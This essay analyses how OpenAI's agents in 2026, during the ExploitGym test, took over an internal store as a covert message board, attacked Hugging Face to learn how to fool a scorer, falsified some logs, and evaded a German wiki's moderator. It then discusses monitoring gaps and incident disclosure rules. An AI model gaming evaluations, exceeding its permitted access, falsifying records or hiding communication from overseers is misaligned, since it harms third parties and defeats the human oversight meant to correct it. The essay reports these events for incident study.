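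By 26 May, agents were also reaching the internet during tasks for which OpenAI had not allowed it. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed some of this internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. In late August, the company was still reviewing why they hadn't.

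On 27 June a security tool flagged an agent scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can attack software, and found that the agents were using the store as a message board. They said the test did not need to stop. The scan may have looked normal to them because the agents were supposed to be hacking.

The agents then used the store so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. Responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it, so they shut it down, preserved its storage and had a clean replacement running by 6 July. Replacing the store wiped the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response didn't know about the board or how much the messages mattered, although the on-call staff had found it eight days earlier. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new board.

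Two members of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and a colleague from Redwood Research wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents used the new board and had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

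About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruders had affected its data. On 19 July another security alert, about unusual account activity inside OpenAI, started an investigation. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

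The attack was detected after nine days and the unauthorised messages after 69 days. The internal team had seen part of the problem about eight weeks before the company understood it. This looks like diffusion of responsibility, since one group saw the board in May, another found it in June and a third rebuilt the store in July without understanding what the first two had seen.

### A reader that didn't exist

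The June alert, the July crash and the final alert all came from network activity, an overloaded service or unusual account use, not from a monitor reading the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had such monitors for most of its staff's coding agents, as it described in March, but didn't run them on these tests.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents were often explicit about what was happening. One that declined to join wrote, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." But OpenAI had improved its monitors after studying the incident, so the claim has the same weakness as its replay of the long-running model's misbehaviour. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the staff who investigated let the test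 continue. OpenAI now requires responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Within hours of setting up the new board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks without solving them. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they got each answer. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

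### How much of the record survived

METR estimates that its data covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. The estimate comes from tracing 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them, so it could easily be off by five percentage points. METR attributes the gap partly to resets of the agents' computing environments, and some transcripts also seem to end early. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, asks why OpenAI failed to preserve about 10% of the agents' logs, but METR doesn't quite say that OpenAI did. OpenAI may have lost the missing part or never recorded it.

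Some of the surviving records were false. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the log show a different command from the one they ran. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. It saw no sign that agents had successfully rewritten their logs on a larger scale, but it couldn't rule this out. By contrast, the software that decides a welfare claim doesn't try to edit the claimant's file, though the file may be incomplete or wrong.

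Less independent evidence exists for the earlier months. OpenAI limited the investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July, and METR saw only one transcript from before the store was rebuilt. OpenAI's report dates some messages from May and June to the minute, so some records of the first board evidently survived the rebuild.

The stored transcripts let the investigators reconstruct a great deal, including which agents gave orders and why some refused to take part. The investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and took some time to notice its mistakes. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the model did not make clear in its summary that this was deceptive.

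The investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, including experiments. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the same series of tests. A company can afford to examine some transcripts this closely after an incident, but routine monitoring has to be much cheaper and will probably miss more.

### The German wiki

In the same months, other OpenAI agents were leaving messages for one another on public websites. They were allowed to browse the web, and they shared answers because their tasks seem to have had time limits. Agents made test edits on one wiki on 11 May and began posting on another, DseWiki, on 24 May (Willison, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, 2026). DseWiki, a German site for programmers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment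 disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026).

A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June, nine days after they began, and deleted them as spam. The agents came back in greater numbers and made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

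The moderator saw the harm quickly but had little chance of understanding it. About half the agents used names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can type a name like that. It would have been hard to tell from the wiki alone whether the posts came from a company's experiment or a prankster.

Independent researchers in a group called the Nightingale collective recognised the pattern. After the Hugging Face attack, they searched for other traces of AI agents online, using an AI model to suggest kinds of websites where agents might be able to write. They found DseWiki in late August, about three months after the first posts there, and published their report on 4 September. The moderator had deleted many pages, but the researchers could rebuild them from the wiki's edit history. Outsiders found this case partly because the records were on a website where OpenAI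 didn't control access.

Others soon found more affected websites. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task involving cancer statistics in Iowa. Traces also appeared in Vanderbilt University's public web statistics, because agents had requested one news page tens of thousands of times. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reports that volunteers were still finding new sites the next day. The researchers' evidence linking these sites to OpenAI is circumstantial, and it may be weaker for some sites than for DseWiki.

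### What OpenAI knew about the wiki

A Reuters investigation, reprinted by Geo News as *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), quotes two people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet while dealing with the Hugging Face attack. Four people said some investigators had wanted to look into such activity more widely but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It said the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and so didn't belong in its report on that incident.

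Some OpenAI staff may have known much earlier. The Nightingale researchers found that visitors linked to OpenAI had looked at the wiki, and that the agents' activity stopped abruptly afterwards. They inferred, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. If so, someone at the company probably knew by late June. But a training run can also end for ordinary reasons, and the burst of edits in July suggests that any shutdown was incomplete.

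On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. It said it considered the episode misalignment similar to cases it had already made public, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour. It did not say when it had learned of the wiki. Without a standard, OpenAI had no obvious procedure to follow, but it could still have told the wiki's moderator, who was cleaning up after its agents. Pat Ryan, a member of the US Congress, said that after the Hugging Face attack he and a colleague had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer.

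Compared with the Hugging Face case, this part of the story better fits the view that institutions keep harm hidden. In that earlier case, OpenAI's own account describes people failing to connect what they saw, whereas the anonymous insiders describe people who knew about the wiki and didn't disclose it. Their evidence is weaker than the documents the Robodebt inquiry obtained, because the sources are unnamed and OpenAI partly denies their claims.

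The Australian government faced a similar delay. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't learn of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Even if the agent did very little, three months is a long time for the government to be unable to check what it did.

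### Disclosure rules and deadlines

In September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour in training, testing and use, along with six incidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the framework is voluntary, so the company can choose what to leave out. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

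OpenAI also reviewed records from millions of past training and test runs. It found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply during one run that helped produce the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. The evidence was in the stored records, but OpenAI measured the trend only once it knew what to look for.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and a code of practice spells out the Act's duties. Nolan gives the deadlines as 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have met a 15-day limit. Such a deadline can shorten the time between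 recognising an incident and reporting it, but not the time a company takes to recognise it, which was most of the delay in the Hugging Face case. A report to a regulator also may not reach the public or the people affected.

No American law required OpenAI to disclose these incidents. METR wants AI companies to log such behaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

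*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators would need: the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. It recommends that developers keep this material and provide it on request, because public reports usually omit sensitive details such as an agent's reasoning.

By that standard, METR had good logs but limited access. It couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search the company's systems itself. OpenAI extended the visit from two days to six and supplied many more transcripts after METR pointed out gaps, but it could have refused. The wiki researchers had the agents' messages without their instructions or reasoning, so they could show what the agents did but had to guess at much of the cause.

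### Why conspicuous failures are a poor test

Much of this behaviour occurred in training or testing, under conditions that differ from ordinary use. After the attack, OpenAI found that agents taking ExploitGym could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when given the instructions and software setup used in ChatGPT. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a company's customer-service agent will misbehave. They are better evidence of how an AI developer responds to warning signs, since the same developer has to notice problems during training and testing and in ordinary use.

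The incidents were also very easy to notice. Agents crashed a server, scanned a network and filled an abandoned wiki with thousands of posts. A refund agent that turns down slightly too many customers would do none of this, so it would not have set off any of the alerts OpenAI received.

One of OpenAI's first six disclosures is closer to the subtle kind. A model had answered a question by writing a program, but its instructions required it to cite a web page, so it uploaded a file of its own and cited that. OpenAI said this had happened several times and the earliest example dated from October 2025, eleven months before the disclosure. A user who followed the link might have been unable to tell that the model had created the source.
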